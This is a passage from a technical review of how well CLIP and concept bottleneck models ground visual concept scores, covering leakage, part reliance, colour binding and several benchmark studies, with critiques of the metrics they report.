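Even when a score depends on only a small patch, it may be the wrong patch. Each BagNet feature corresponds to a known patch, so Saralajew and colleagues could trace every score to its patch and compare the patch's position with the body parts marked in CUB. They counted a hit when the patch lay within about 34 pixels of the correct part in an image 224 pixels wide.

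| Part named by the concept | Hits, species-level labels | Hits, per-image labels |
|---|---|---|
| Head or bill | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

With species-level labels, the model mostly used the head to predict attributes of the body, wings and tail. The head distinguishes species well, and every bird of a species has the same labels, so training rewarded the model for predicting all the attributes from the head. Per-image labels reduced the problem, but tails and legs remained difficult. The test includes only concepts that were present and correctly predicted, so whenever it found the model using the wrong region, the prediction was still correct.

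Blurring parts of the bird gave a similar result. The BagNet model's concept scores, which range from −1 to 1, fell by 0.44 on average when the part named in the concept was blurred. This drop was 0.36 larger than under a random mask, but only 0.15 larger than when an unrelated part was blurred. Blurring the head lowered the scores of head concepts by 0.76, while blurring any other part lowered the scores of concepts about that part by only 0.14 on average.

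The CEM's concept scores changed even less. Blurring the named part lowered them by only 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, although it changed the predicted species in 19% of cases. Someone checking the scores would have seen no reason for the new prediction.

### How much of this applies to CLIP

The models in this audit were ResNets and BagNets that learned their concepts from CUB's own labels, and none used CLIP. The findings about the labels still apply to any model. If a study compares CLIP's scores with species-level labels, CLIP can do well by recognising the species and associating it with its usual markings. It would lose accuracy if it correctly scored a hidden wing as not visible.

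The 37.5% reference point applies to one list of 112 concepts, so it can't be compared directly with results from other lists. The label-free CBM, for example, reaches 74.3% on CUB using 211 phrases that GPT-3 wrote. Even if every score were grounded, those phrases could carry more information about species than the 112 attributes do.

CLIP's design allows some of the routes that Saralajew and colleagues identify and blocks others. Its image vector summarises the whole image, so a score for "red wing" can depend on the head, the background or anything else. CLIP also compares every phrase with this same vector. In the audit, making all concepts share one feature vector lowered the ResNet-50's concept accuracy from 95.8% to 82.5%. A vector can be very close to two concept directions only if those directions are close to each other, and this also applies to CLIP's cosine scores.

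In an ordinary concept bottleneck model (CBM) that Saralajew and colleagues examined, the lengths of the feature and weight vectors accounted for 99.7% of the variation in concept scores. CLIP's cosine similarity, by contrast, ignores the length of the image vector. Class labels also do not affect concept scores computed directly from CLIP's text vectors, or those of the label-free CBM, which fits its concept layer to CLIP's scores before it trains the classifier.

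The finding about reliance on the head is harder to apply to CLIP, because species-level labels caused much of that reliance and CLIP was never trained on them. CLIP might show a similar reliance for another reason, if web captions name a bird more often than they describe its wings. Finding out would require testing CLIP itself, for example by changing one attribute in a photograph and leaving the rest alone.

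The direct evidence on leakage in CLIP-based CBMs is mixed. Debole and colleagues found that the label-free CBM and LaBo both leaked on Shapes3d, a set of synthetic scenes. VLG-CBM largely avoided leakage there but predicted the classes poorly. On the CelebA faces, VLG-CBM leaked heavily, while LaBo did about as well as a CBM trained on human labels. On CUB, LaBo and VLG-CBM did not leak, but the CBM trained on human labels leaked a lot. CBMs that take their labels from CLIP therefore do not always leak more than those trained on human labels.

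### When leakage may be useful

A concept vocabulary almost never contains everything that distinguishes the classes. A model without the concept "scales" will be poor at recognising reptiles, however well it detects stripes and fur. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that such a model must either leak information or be inaccurate, and that users will rarely accept an inaccurate model.

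He calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. Suppose the model's version of each concept has a part $\bar C_i$, which a person overwrites when correcting the concept, and a remainder $R_i$. Then

$$
I(Y;R\mid C)\approx I(Y;X\mid C)\qquad\text{and}\qquad I(Y;\bar C_i\mid R_i,\hat C_{-i})\approx I(Y;C_i\mid C_{-i})
$$

where $X$ is the image and the subscript $-i$ means all concepts except $i$. The left-hand condition requires the remainders to hold whatever the image reveals about the class beyond the true concepts. The right-hand condition requires the part that people correct to add as much about the class as the true concept would. A correction then has its intended effect, and the extra information survives it.

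To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a loss that replaces predicted concepts with their true values during training and penalises wrong class predictions. He tested it on CUB with only 22 concepts. A CBM trained to avoid leakage got 47.6% of the species right, while one with the same 22 concepts, 500 additional unnamed outputs and the new loss got 73.3%. Their mean concept AUROC was nearly equal, at 93.9% for the first and 93.7% for the second, and the second, leaky model responded better to corrections.

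The two models also gave the most weight to mostly the same concepts. For each species, he compared the five concepts with the largest weights in each model's final layer, and on average 4.3 of them matched. Two copies of the CBM without leakage, trained from different random starting points, shared 4.5. When the leaky model was trained without the new loss, the overlap was only 2.0. He concludes that a well-trained leaky model is no less interpretable by the field's usual measures, and that the claim that it is less interpretable cannot be tested until its supporters define interpretability.

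These results refute the view that leakage always makes corrections useless. They are weaker evidence about grounding, because neither concept accuracy nor the response to corrections shows which part of the image a score depends on. In another experiment, he assigned concepts to 22 ordinary neurons in a network and trained it with the new loss but no concept loss. Correcting those neurons still improved its species predictions, and their outputs matched the concept labels with a mean AUROC of 80.8%. He takes this as a sign that the loss draws each concept to its assigned neuron. It also means that a model can respond well to corrections without being trained to detect the concepts.

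Although he defends leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leaked information may include shortcuts that fail on new data. He also shows that some leaky models stop responding to corrections when the vocabulary is incomplete. Saralajew and colleagues agree that leakage can be benign, but they want researchers to find out where the additional accuracy comes from before crediting it to the concepts.

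Most CLIP-based CBMs do not meet his conditions. They represent each concept by a single number with no separate remainder, so a person who corrects "red wing" also erases any other information the classifier was getting from that score. The hybrid model of Yuksekgonul and colleagues comes closer because it keeps the additional information in a separate correction. The new loss also needs true concept values during training, which researchers hoped to avoid collecting. If CLIP's scores were used instead, the classifier would learn to respond to CLIP's version of "red wing", including any systematic errors.

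## How closely CLIP's concept labels match human labels

The most direct way to check CLIP's concept labels is to give it a vocabulary written by experts and compare its scores with the labels people gave the same images. Debole and colleagues point out that most studies of CBMs with machine-made labels focus on task accuracy instead. The comparison is also difficult when the vocabulary comes from a language model, because nobody has labelled the photographs with those phrases, and some of them describe things a photograph can't show, such as sounds. After filtering, the label-free CBM's vocabulary for CUB still contained "a loud, harsh cry", and LaBo's contained "song is a trill".

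### Agreement on birds, animals and objects

In *Improving Concept Alignment in Vision-Language Concept Bottleneck Models*, Selvaraj, Guo and colleagues (2024) compared CLIP's concept labels with human labels on three datasets, using an OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 encoder. They used all 312 CUB attributes, 18 attributes from RIVAL (the source of the RIVAL10 images that Moayeri and colleagues scored) and 85 from AwA2, a collection of animal photographs. They also trained a linear classifier to predict each image's class from the same concept scores.

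| | CUB | RIVAL | AwA2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of concepts | 312 | 18 | 85 |
| Class accuracy | 75.84% | 95.63% | 90.14% |
| Concept accuracy | 24.43% | 58.85% | 49.02% |

The class accuracies are high and the concept accuracies are low, which is unsurprising because a classifier can do well on meaningless concepts. Selvaraj and colleagues give no formula for the concept accuracies, so how low they really are is harder to judge.

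These figures are too low to be the ordinary share of correct yes-or-no labels at a sensible cut-off. A CUB photograph has roughly 30 of the 312 attributes, about one for each of the 28 questions the workers answered, so a labeller that called every attribute absent would be right about 90% of the time. The figures may instead be the share of CLIP's highest-scoring concepts for each image that are correct. Random choices would then get about 10% on CUB, and 24.43% would be poor but clearly better than chance. Alternatively, the cut-off may have been so low that CLIP marked most concepts as present, in which case the figure reflects the cut-off more than the encoder. Either way, it would be wrong to conclude that CLIP misjudges three out of four attributes.

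Selvaraj and colleagues also measured the distance between CLIP's 312 concept scores and the human labels. This measure has a similar problem. The average distance on the CUB test images was 14.04. If the labels are zeros and ones, with about 30 ones per image, marking every concept absent would give a distance of only about 5.5 ($\sqrt{30}$). The distance must therefore depend heavily on how the scores were scaled.

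With the same encoder and measure, concept accuracy on CUB rose from 24.43% to 63.53% after Selvaraj and colleagues trained an extra layer with nine labelled photographs per species. So the encoder's features contain much information about the attributes that the text vectors don't capture.

The AwA2 figure is also harder to interpret because the dataset's attributes include "smelly", "fast" and "hunter", which aren't visible in a photograph. People know these things about an animal once they have recognised it.

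### One colour for every part

Selvaraj and colleagues found that CLIP tends to assign a bird's main colour to all of its parts. For one photograph of a red bird, the eight highest-scoring phrases gave a red or rufous colour to the breast, crown, belly, forehead, eye, upper tail, wing and under tail, with scores from 0.282 to 0.294. After the extra training, the top phrases for the same photograph included a black eye and a black wing.

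For an image of an orange and black bird, seven of CLIP's top eight phrases described orange parts. One of these was "a orange coloured throat", but the other phrase was "a black coloured throat". CLIP evidently detected both colours but did not match them to the right parts. Selvaraj and colleagues attribute such errors to CLIP's known difficulty in linking attributes to the right objects.

In the examples shown, the top eight phrases for each bird all describe colour, and none describe bill shape, wing pattern or size. This is limited evidence that CLIP misses those other features, because its contrastive loss gives different phrases no common zero point. "A striped wing" could score below "a red coloured wing" on nearly every photograph, including those of striped wings. A list of top phrases for one image therefore reflects both these general differences between phrases and what is in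 the picture. A fairer test would compare different images' scores for the same phrase, or give each phrase its own cut-off.

### A separate cut-off for each concept

Debole and colleagues did the second of these, testing three labellers: CLIP, the object detector Grounding DINO, and LLaVA-Phi3, a small language model that accepts images. All three used the same expert vocabulary for each dataset. Shapes3d, the set of synthetic scenes, has 42 concepts, such as "azure wall" and "very small object". The CelebA faces have 39, and CUB has the usual 112.

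Grounding DINO and LLaVA give yes-or-no answers, but CLIP gives a score. For each concept $i$, Debole and colleagues therefore fitted a weight $w_i$ and a bias $b_i$ that turn the cosine similarity $s_i$ into a probability:

$$
p_i=\sigma(w_i s_i+b_i)
$$

They presumably counted a concept as present when $p_i$ was above one half. (The published rule says "above 0", which is always true of a logistic function and must be a misprint.)

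This procedure favours CLIP in two ways. It uses human labels from part of the test set to set the cut-off, although CLIP's main attraction is that it needs no such labels. The weight can also be negative, so a score that falls when the concept is present would still count as useful.

Debole and colleagues report precision, the share of a labeller's positive answers that are right, and recall, the share of actual positives that it finds.

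| Labeller | Shapes3d: precision, recall | CelebA: precision, recall | CUB: precision, recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32, 0.30 | 0.58, 0.65 | 0.53, 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18, 0.64 | 0.56, 0.54 | 0.97, 0.90 |
| LLaVA-Phi3 | 0.13, 0.13 | 0.69, 0.67 | 0.92, 0.66 |

Debole and colleagues describe CLIP's scores on CUB, 0.53 and 0.58, as macro averages for each concept. This normally means calculating precision and recall separately for "present" and "absent", then taking the mean of each. A labeller that always answers "absent" would then have a recall of 0.50, because it finds none of the positives and all of the negatives. If the scores were averaged this way, CLIP's recall of 0.58 is only slightly better than that of a labeller that ignores the image.

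If the figures cover only "present", they indicate much better performance. CLIP would find 58% of the attributes that a bird has, and just over half of its positive answers would be right, even though most attributes are absent from most birds. The Shapes3d column fits this reading more easily, because with the usual averaging, LLaVA's recall of 0.13 would be far worse than the recall from answering "absent" every time.

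### What the "AUC" figures can mean

The same study also reports a measure that needs no cut-off, which helps to decide between these readings, but its values are puzzling. Debole and colleagues call it AUC and describe it as the area under the ROC curve, which is the AUROC that Moayeri and colleagues used. They report 0.30 for CLIP on Shapes3d, 0.38 on CelebA and 0.25 on CUB, all below the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

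An AUROC of 0.25 would be worse than chance, because CLIP would usually give the higher score to the bird without the attribute. Reversing the scores would give 0.75, a respectable result. An AUROC as low as 0.25 is hard to believe, since there is no obvious reason photographs of yellow wings should score lower for "yellow wing" than other photographs. Moayeri and colleagues also found an AUROC of about 0.8 for scores in CLIP's space on RIVAL10.

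The values would make more sense as areas under the precision-recall curve, where chance equals the share of images that have the concept. Every Shapes3d picture has five of the 42 concepts: a floor colour, a wall colour, an object colour, a size and a shape. Chance therefore averages 5/42, or 0.12, and CLIP's 0.30 would be well above it. The 112 CUB concepts come from 28 questions. If a species has at most about one answer to each question, at most about a quarter of the concepts are present, and CLIP's 0.25 would be little or no better than random scores.

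This would also support the less favourable reading of the precision and recall figures. If CLIP found 58% of the attributes with a precision of 0.53, the area under its precision-recall curve should be well above 0.25. Debole and colleagues attribute the mismatch between their two measures to the fitted weights and biases, but a positive weight and a bias don't change the order of the images, and the area under either curve depends only on that order.

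It remains unclear what the paper's 0.25 measures, so it should not be compared directly with an AUROC from another study. Comparisons within the paper's own results are safer because every model is scored with the same measure.

### Classifiers trained on these labels

Debole and colleagues trained a CBM on each source of labels and compared the concepts the models learned. The table gives their results on CUB. The F1 score combines precision and recall for species predictions, and "concept area" is what they call AUC.

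| Model | Source of labels | Species F1 | Concept area | Disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CBM | people | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| VLG-CBM | Grounding DINO | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Simple CBM | LLaVA-Phi3 | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| Label-free CBM | CLIP | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| LaBo | CLIP | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.18 |

The label-free CBM identifies species almost as well as the ordinary CBM (0.68 against 0.69), although its concepts are far worse. It builds on a ResNet-18 already trained to recognize the CUB species. LaBo does not, and Debole and colleagues attribute its low F1 to this difference. The gap between task performance and concept quality is even clearer on CelebA, where the task was to predict gender. Both CLIP-based models did this better than the CBM trained on human labels (0.97 and 0.99 against 0.95), but their areas under the curve for concepts were much lower (0.38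 and 0.41 against 0.75).

The last column shows whether an output carries information about its own concept or about many others. Debole and colleagues trained a random forest to predict every human label from all of the model's outputs, and recorded how much each prediction relied on each output. Let $P_{ij}$ be the share of output $i$'s total importance that goes to predicting label $j$. With $k$ concepts, the disentanglement of output $i$ is

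$$
D_i=1+\sum_{j=1}^{k}P_{ij}\log_k P_{ij}
$$

An output's score is 1 if it helps predict only one label and 0 if it helps predict all labels equally. A model's score is a weighted average of its outputs' scores.

These values can be converted into a number of concepts, because an output that is equally useful for $m$ of the $k$ concept labels has $D_i=1-\ln m/\ln k$. With 112 concepts, the ordinary CBM's 0.75 corresponds to an output that is informative about roughly three concepts, and LaBo's 0.18 to one that is informative about 48. Some overlap is unavoidable because bird attributes go together. For example, a bird with a yellow belly often has a yellow breast. But the ordinary CBM's outputs overlapped much less on the same birds.

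This agrees with what Selvaraj and colleagues saw in individual photographs. If a yellow bird raises the scores for a yellow throat, tail, belly and bill together, those scores mostly measure how yellow the bird is. Similarly, in the Shapes3d results, the CLIP-based models' output for "green object" also varied with lime objects and with green and lime floors and walls.

### Why the other labellers did so well on birds

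Grounding DINO did well on CUB, with a precision of 0.97 and recall of 0.90, but poorly on Shapes3d and CelebA, so the CUB result alone is not a good reason to replace CLIP with a detector. It is odd that a model that identifies the colour of a bird's nape almost perfectly does badly at telling a red wall from a blue one. Debole and colleagues suggest that the synthetic scenes are too unlike the detector's training images. That may well explain the Shapes3d result, but CelebA consists of photographs, and Grounding DINO's precision and recall there were only 0.56 and 0.54.

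The way the detector was prompted may explain part of the difference. CUB's 112 concepts normally come with species labels. If Grounding DINO is prompted only with the concepts that belong to the pictured species, every box it draws counts as correct, even one around the wrong part or the whole bird. Debole and colleagues do not say whether they prompted it with all 112 concepts for each photograph or only those of the species. Until that is known, the 0.97 is weak evidence that the detector can distinguish a black nape from a grey one.

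According to the preprint by Debole and colleagues, each question to LLaVA first gave the image's class and then asked whether the concept was present. A model trained on text about birds can answer many such questions without using the photograph, and those answers would score well against labels assigned by species. In CelebA the class is the person's gender, which is a strong hint about moustaches and lipstick, so LLaVA's lead on that dataset (0.69 and 0.67) is partly suspect too. CLIP's text included no such hint. A fair comparison would withhold the class from all three labellers and score them against per-image labels, even though those labels contain errors.

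The labellers are also old or small by the standards of late 2026. In the 2026 journal version of their paper, Debole and colleagues say that larger models, such as the vision version of Llama 3.2, might label better, but they left them out because of the computation required. Their results therefore show the quality of the labels that common CBM methods were using, and do not set a limit on what current multimodal models can do. A newer encoder does not always produce better labels, however, as DINOv3's concept accuracy on Elements showed.

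### Colour, shape, pattern and size

Of the 112 CUB concepts that Debole and colleagues list, 82 are colours. Six of these describe the bird's main colour, and the other 76 give the colour of one part or region, such as "buff nape". The remaining 30 concepts cover bill shape and length, wing and tail shape, body shape, head markings, patterns and size. A low average on CUB therefore mainly reflects how well CLIP labels the colours of parts, and its performance on bill shapes has little effect on that average.

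The list also contains no red, orange or green, because Koh and colleagues filtered out those colors as too rare. Most CBM studies therefore don't measure accuracy on "red wing", and a good result on the 112 listed concepts would not show that CLIP can label a red wing.

The only hint of how well CLIP labels size comes from Shapes3d. Debole and colleagues report that the CLIP-based models' outputs carried little information about the object's shape, and they number the affected concepts 30 to 38. In their published list, however, almost all of those concepts are sizes, and the four shapes come later, so either the text or the numbering is wrong. If the numbering is right, the models failed on size, which is understandable. The vocabulary divides size into eight steps from "miniscule" to "enormous", including "slightly big", and a person who saw only one picture would also struggle to apply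 these words. Some of the colour words are similarly arbitrary, since the list treats green and lime as different colours. The low figures on Shapes3d therefore reflect the choice of words as much as CLIP's vision.

Several CelebA concepts, such as "attractive" and "big nose", are matters of opinion, so a mismatch with the human label is not necessarily a mistake. Another concept, "no beard", is a negation. It was among the most entangled outputs in both CLIP-based models, which fits Bhalla and colleagues' finding that adding "not" to a word barely changes its text vector. It would be better to use CLIP to label images for "beard" and then reverse the labels.

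On this evidence, CLIP's labels are good enough for ranking images by simple, visible attributes of common objects. The RIVAL10 result of Moayeri and colleagues is the best support for this. Scores of that quality are accurate enough for searching a collection or choosing which images a person should look at first, but not for replacing a human label on each image.

Labels for the colours of individual parts do not meet even this standard. The two studies use different encoders, vocabularies and measures, and neither fully defines its figures, but their results agree, and the examples from individual birds suggest why the labels fall short. Neither study reports separate results for shape, pattern or size, so there is no good basis for trusting or dismissing those labels.

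Anyone who needs such a concept can test it with a small labelled sample. With 50 images that show the concept and 50 that don't, an AUROC of 0.8 has a margin of error of about ±0.09, which is precise enough to tell a useful score from a useless one. Both groups should show the same kinds of object, or a high AUROC may reflect differences between the objects rather than the concept.

### White blood cells

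Medical images are a harder case because the concepts are specialised and the labels matter more. Earlier CBM studies often used HAM10000, a skin-lesion dataset. Selvaraj and colleagues instead chose WBCAtt, a dataset of white blood cell images, because its images come with attribute labels. The 31 attributes describe the cells' form and help in diagnosing a variety of conditions. The researchers used PLIP, a CLIP-like model for pathology images, instead of ordinary CLIP.

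| Method | Attribute accuracy |
|---|---|
| PLIP's concept scores | 42.56% |
| PLIP with extra training on half of the attribute labels | 64.19% |
| Ordinary attribute predictor without text concepts | 66.11% |

This experiment had no classification step, so the figures cover only the attributes. They don't include a chance level, which may not be far below 42.56%. If the 31 attributes are the possible answers to about a dozen questions, as CUB's attributes are to 28 questions, each question has two or three options on average. Picking one at random would then be right about 40% of the time.

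Specialised pretraining evidently did not make the raw scores reliable. PLIP learned from pathology images on medical Twitter, where the accompanying text probably names a disease more often than it describes the shape of a nucleus. The wording only partly explains the errors, because the predictor that learns directly from human labels, without the text vectors, is also wrong about a third of the time. Better phrases for the 31 attributes would therefore be unlikely to lift PLIP much above 66%. Closing most of the gap to that predictor took human labels for half of the attributes, which avoids much less human labelling than researchers were looking for when they turned to CLIP.

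## Whether the score follows the attribute or the object it usually belongs to

CLIP could score "yellow crown" correctly on most bird photographs without using the crown. If it recognises a species and has learned that the species has a yellow crown, it will score the phrase highly wherever that species appears. This shortcut can't be detected in ordinary photographs, because a species and its markings almost always occur together. Researchers therefore look for images in which they don't, or make them.

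A score could also depend on the named colour appearing somewhere other than the named part. A Blue Jay has blue on its back, wings and tail as well as its crown, so the score for "blue crown" has at least three possible sources: the crown, the blue elsewhere on the bird, and the species itself. The table lists how different edits to the photograph should affect that score.

| If the score depends on | Hide the crown | Make the crown yellow | Remove the whole bird |
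|---|---|---|---|
| the crown | falls | falls | falls |
| blue anywhere on the bird | falls slightly | falls slightly | falls |
| the species | hardly changes | hardly changes | falls |

Removing the whole bird lowers the score in every case, so that edit can't show which source CLIP uses.

### Photographs with the part out of view

Kazmierczak and colleagues ran their three-group comparison on real photographs. For "long tail", the groups were Orchard Orioles with a visible tail, Orchard Orioles with the tail out of view, and Least Auklets, which don't have long tails. They built 29 such combinations: ten from CUB, ten from ImageNet and nine from MonumAI, a set of 908 photographs of monuments in four architectural styles. For each combination, they drew random images ten times and averaged CLIP's scores within each group.

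| Dataset | Part visible | Same class, part not visible | Other class | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 15.58 | 15.61 | 12.73 | 0.50 |
| MonumAI | 18.16 | 18.09 | 16.71 | 0.40 |
| ImageNet | 19.35 | 19.18 | 14.82 | 0.40 |

The scores appear to be cosines multiplied by 100. On CUB, average scores for images of the same species with and without the part visible differ by only 0.03, and the images without it score higher. Switching to another species lowers the average by almost 3 points. In the other two datasets, the difference is also small within a class and much larger between classes.

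The failure rate is the share of comparisons in which the group without the visible part got the higher average score. A score unaffected by the part's visibility would fail about half the time, as CLIP's did on CUB. The rate of 0.40 on the other datasets is slightly better, but nine or ten combinations are too few to distinguish it from chance. Drawing new images for the same combination adds little independent evidence.

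The failure rate compares group averages, so it doesn't show how well the score sorts individual images. Kazmierczak and colleagues measure this with AUROC, where 0.5 is chance. When CLIP's score was used to distinguish images in which a part was visible from images of the same class in which it wasn't, the AUROC was 0.485 on CUB, 0.495 on ImageNet and 0.550 on MonumAI.

These results make the AUROC of about 0.8 that Moayeri and colleagues found on RIVAL10 weaker evidence that the score follows the attribute. Their comparison mixed images of different classes, so a score based only on which objects usually have the attribute could still produce a high AUROC. The two studies also differ in encoders and concepts, but the drop to chance within a class suggests that a good part of the 0.8 comes from recognising the object.

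The CUB result is the weakest of the three because Kazmierczak and colleagues used boxes drawn by the detector Grounding DINO to decide which parts were visible, and nobody checked by eye. One of their combinations compares Whip-poor-wills with and without a visible "brown or grayish body", but few photographs of the bird are likely to hide its body. The detector probably missed an attribute in plain view in some of the "not visible" images, in which case even a perfect score would fail to separate the groups. ImageNet and MonumAI don't have this problem because their part labels come from existing annotations, yet CLIP did little better on them.

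Kazmierczak and colleagues also point out that images without the part are more often close-ups, which tends to raise CLIP's scores. This could cancel out a small response to the part. The test therefore shows that the class affects the score far more than the part's visibility does, but visibility may still have a small effect.

### Generated birds with one attribute changed

A generated image can change one marking on a bird while keeping its species and pose. *SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) contains 38,400 such images of 33 CUB species, with 50 images for each of 768 pairings of a species with an attribute it doesn't normally have.

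The image generator FLUX.1-dev often fails at this task when it has only a text prompt. Asked for a Blue Jay with a yellow crown, it drew an ordinary Blue Jay, which suggests that generators have a similar habit of filling in the usual marking. Bader and colleagues got around this by generating two images together. A generator of this kind starts from random noise and, at each step, predicts the noise that remains and removes some of it. They started both images from the same noise, with the prompt "Blue Jay with a yellow crown" for one and "bird with a yellow crown" for the other. Let $\epsilon_i^R$ and $\epsilon_i^G$ be the two noise predictions at position $i$. The Blue Jay image then uses

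$$
\bar\epsilon_i^{R}=\begin{cases}\tfrac12\big(\epsilon_i^{R}+\epsilon_i^{G}\big) & \text{if } |\epsilon_i^{R}-\epsilon_i^{G}|\le q_\eta\\[3pt] \epsilon_i^{R} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}
$$

The threshold $q_\eta$ selects the share $\eta$ of positions where the predictions differ least, and these positions get the average. The other image follows the same rule with the roles reversed. At the start $\eta$ is 1, so both images develop identically and acquire the rough layout of a bird with a yellow crown. The share then falls to zero, and the generator finishes each image from its own prompt. Bader and colleagues keep the Blue Jay and discard the other bird. For patterns and bill shapes, the second image shows a species known for the attribute, such as a Brown Thrasher for a spotted breast.

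They filtered heavily before and after generating the images:

- They kept the 33 species for which a bird classifier correctly identified all 20 unedited test images from the generator.
- They kept 45 attributes that InternVL-2.5-8B, a multimodal model that answers questions about images, could name with at least 90% accuracy on CUB.
- For each pairing they generated 500 images, discarded those in which InternVL did not see the new attribute, and kept the 50 about which it was most confident. If fewer than 50 remained, they dropped the pairing.
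- Four volunteers checked 40 images per attribute, and Bader and colleagues removed attributes and pairings that looked wrong. This left 32 attributes.

Bader and colleagues used a vision-language model to choose many of the attributes and images on which they then tested other vision-language models. This probably makes the test easier, because it favours changes that such models can detect clearly. It could also let through images that a model would classify as correct but a person would not, though the human checks limit this risk. Volunteers choosing the attribute from a list picked the intended one 92.4% of the time.

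### What CLIP and its successors choose

For each image, Bader and colleagues compared the encoder's scores for all the attributes in one group, such as every crown colour, plus the option "none", and took the highest-scoring option as the answer. The table shows how often each encoder picked the new attribute visible in the image and how often it picked the one the species normally has.

| Encoder | New attribute | Old attribute |
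|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 39.2% | 26.9% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 45.5% | 26.8% |
| SigLIP B/16 | 45.2% | 22.5% |
| SigLIP 400m/16 | 45.7% | 18.3% |
| SigLIP 2 B/16 | 40.0% | 23.4% |
| EVA-CLIP | 46.8% | 22.4% |
| People | 92.4% | 2.7% |
| Random choice | 9.3% | 9.3% |

The encoders picked the new attribute more often than the old one, and at four to five times the rate of random choice. Their scores therefore do respond to the visible change, since encoders that scored attributes only by species would nearly always pick the old attribute. The encoders were still right less than half the time on images that people found easy. SigLIP 2 did worse than the original SigLIP of the same size, so its more varied training did not help here.

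The encoders picked the old attribute two to three times as often as random choice would, which Bader and colleagues interpret as a form of hallucination. The encoders may have recognised the species and picked its usual attribute, but there are other possible causes. Of the 32 new attributes, 27 are colours, and 23 of these change the colour of just one part. A Blue Jay with a yellow crown still has blue wings and a blue tail, which could raise the score for "blue crown". CLIP may also score some phrases, such as "black eye", higher than the alternatives on most photographs, whatever the species.

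A fairer test would score "yellow crown" on edited and unedited images of the same species, so that any general difference between the phrases cancels out. It would also help to separate the images by how well they preserve the species. For 27 of the 33 species, volunteers recognised the original bird in more than half of the images they checked, but only ten species passed 90%. When the bird no longer resembles its species, the species and the attribute conflict less, so the average may understate how strongly a recognisable species skews the encoder's scores.

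Scoring against the ordinary CUB labels, which describe species, gives almost the opposite impression. CLIP ViT-L/14 scored 80.1% on the same kind of multiple-choice test, compared with 74.6% for random choice and 65.3% for the human annotators. The annotators did worse than random choice because they labelled individual photographs rather than species. Since CLIP beats careful observers by this much, the benchmark can't measure whether CLIP sees the attribute.

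### Concept bottleneck models on the same images

Bader and colleagues also tested CBMs trained on CUB's human labels instead of CLIP's scores. These models predict separately whether each concept is present. The last two columns of the table show how often the models trained on yes-or-no labels predicted that each attribute was present.

| Model | Training labels | New attribute | Old attribute |
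|---|---|---|---|
| CBM, independent training | species | 40.8% | 48.4% |
| CBM, joint training | species | 34.3% | 46.0% |
| Separate model for each concept | species | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| CEM | species | 45.7% | 12.8% |
| CBM, independent training | per image | 32.8% | 26.4% |
| CBM, joint training | per image | 27.1% | 32.9% |
| People | | 94.0% | 3.2% |

Bader and colleagues stress that every model detected the new attribute less than 50% of the time, the rate expected from chance. This comparison is less telling than it sounds, because a model that marks almost every attribute as absent will always fall below 50%. The separate models for each concept did this, and four versions trained on the annotators' confidence levels came close, reporting the new attribute in 6% to 13% of cases and the old one in 6% to 8%.

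The gap between the two columns is better evidence, because the two standard CBMs trained on species labels predicted the missing old attribute more often than the visible new one, although they matched about 97% of the labels on real CUB photographs. For a Blue Jay with a yellow crown, one CBM predicted exactly the concepts it had learned for ordinary Blue Jays. Training on per-image labels made the models predict fewer old attributes but did not make them better at detecting the new ones.

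The models may fail partly because these images are generated, while the models had only seen photographs. The 97% was also measured on photographs. Scores on generated birds with no changed attribute would show how much of the drop comes from the change. But unfamiliar images alone wouldn't obviously lead a model to choose the old attribute over the new one.

### Two objects and their colours

An older test supports the idea that CLIP detects a colour without connecting it to the right object. *When are Lemons Purple?* (Yamada, Tang and colleagues, 2022) placed photographs of two different fruits or vegetables side by side on a white background and tested whether CLIP could name the colour of one of them. CLIP scored a sentence such as "In this picture, the color of the lemon is…" completed with each of five colours, and the highest-scoring sentence was taken as its answer.

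CLIP named an object's colour correctly 92.9% of the time when the image showed only that object. When the image showed two objects, it named the correct colour in 1.1% of cases and the other object's colour in 93.2%. For example, it called a lemon purple when the lemon lay next to an aubergine.

This is far worse than guessing, so CLIP must be using the colours systematically. Yamada and colleagues suggest that it treats the picture and the sentence as unordered bags of concepts. The picture contains a lemon, an aubergine, yellow and purple. The word "lemon" already implies yellow, so adding "yellow" improves the match little. Adding "purple" accounts for part of the aubergine, which the sentence doesn't otherwise mention, so "the lemon is purple" fits the whole picture better than "the lemon is yellow".

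They tested this explanation with generated images of fruit and vegetables in unnatural colours, such as a red lemon next to a green aubergine. The word "lemon" does not imply red, so neither colour should have an advantage. CLIP named the right colour 43.6% of the time and the other object's colour 51.7% of the time, so almost all of its answers were colours in the picture. With one unnaturally coloured object, it was right about 80% of the time.

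These controls are evidence against the simplest version of the shortcut. If CLIP just recognised a lemon and returned the usual colour of lemons, it would have labelled a red one "yellow". For single objects, it mostly responds to the colour shown, but it has difficulty matching two colours to the right objects.

The bias also appeared with parts of objects. In 3D scenes showing two objects together, such as a person and a plant, CLIP tended to attribute a part of one to the other. An object's size and position in the picture had little effect on the bias in the fruit test, and the size of CLIP's image encoder also had little effect.

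Other kinds of model did better on the natural fruit pairs:

| Model and output used | Right colour | Other object's colour |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 1.1% | 93.2% |
| BLIP, contrastive | 8.6% | 87.9% |
| BLIP-2, contrastive | 13.8% | 84.0% |
| BLIP-2, matching | 33.0% | 62.7% |
| BLIP-2 with the language model FlanT5 | 60.4% | 37.7% |
| OFA | 85.5% | 7.8% |

The contrastive outputs compare separate image and text vectors, as CLIP does. The matching output processes the image and the text together, and OFA generates its answer word by word. BLIP-2, the newest of these models, dates from 2023, so the table doesn't show how current multimodal models perform. Bader and colleagues used a different task, but their results suggest that later CLIP-style encoders still have trouble with colours and parts.

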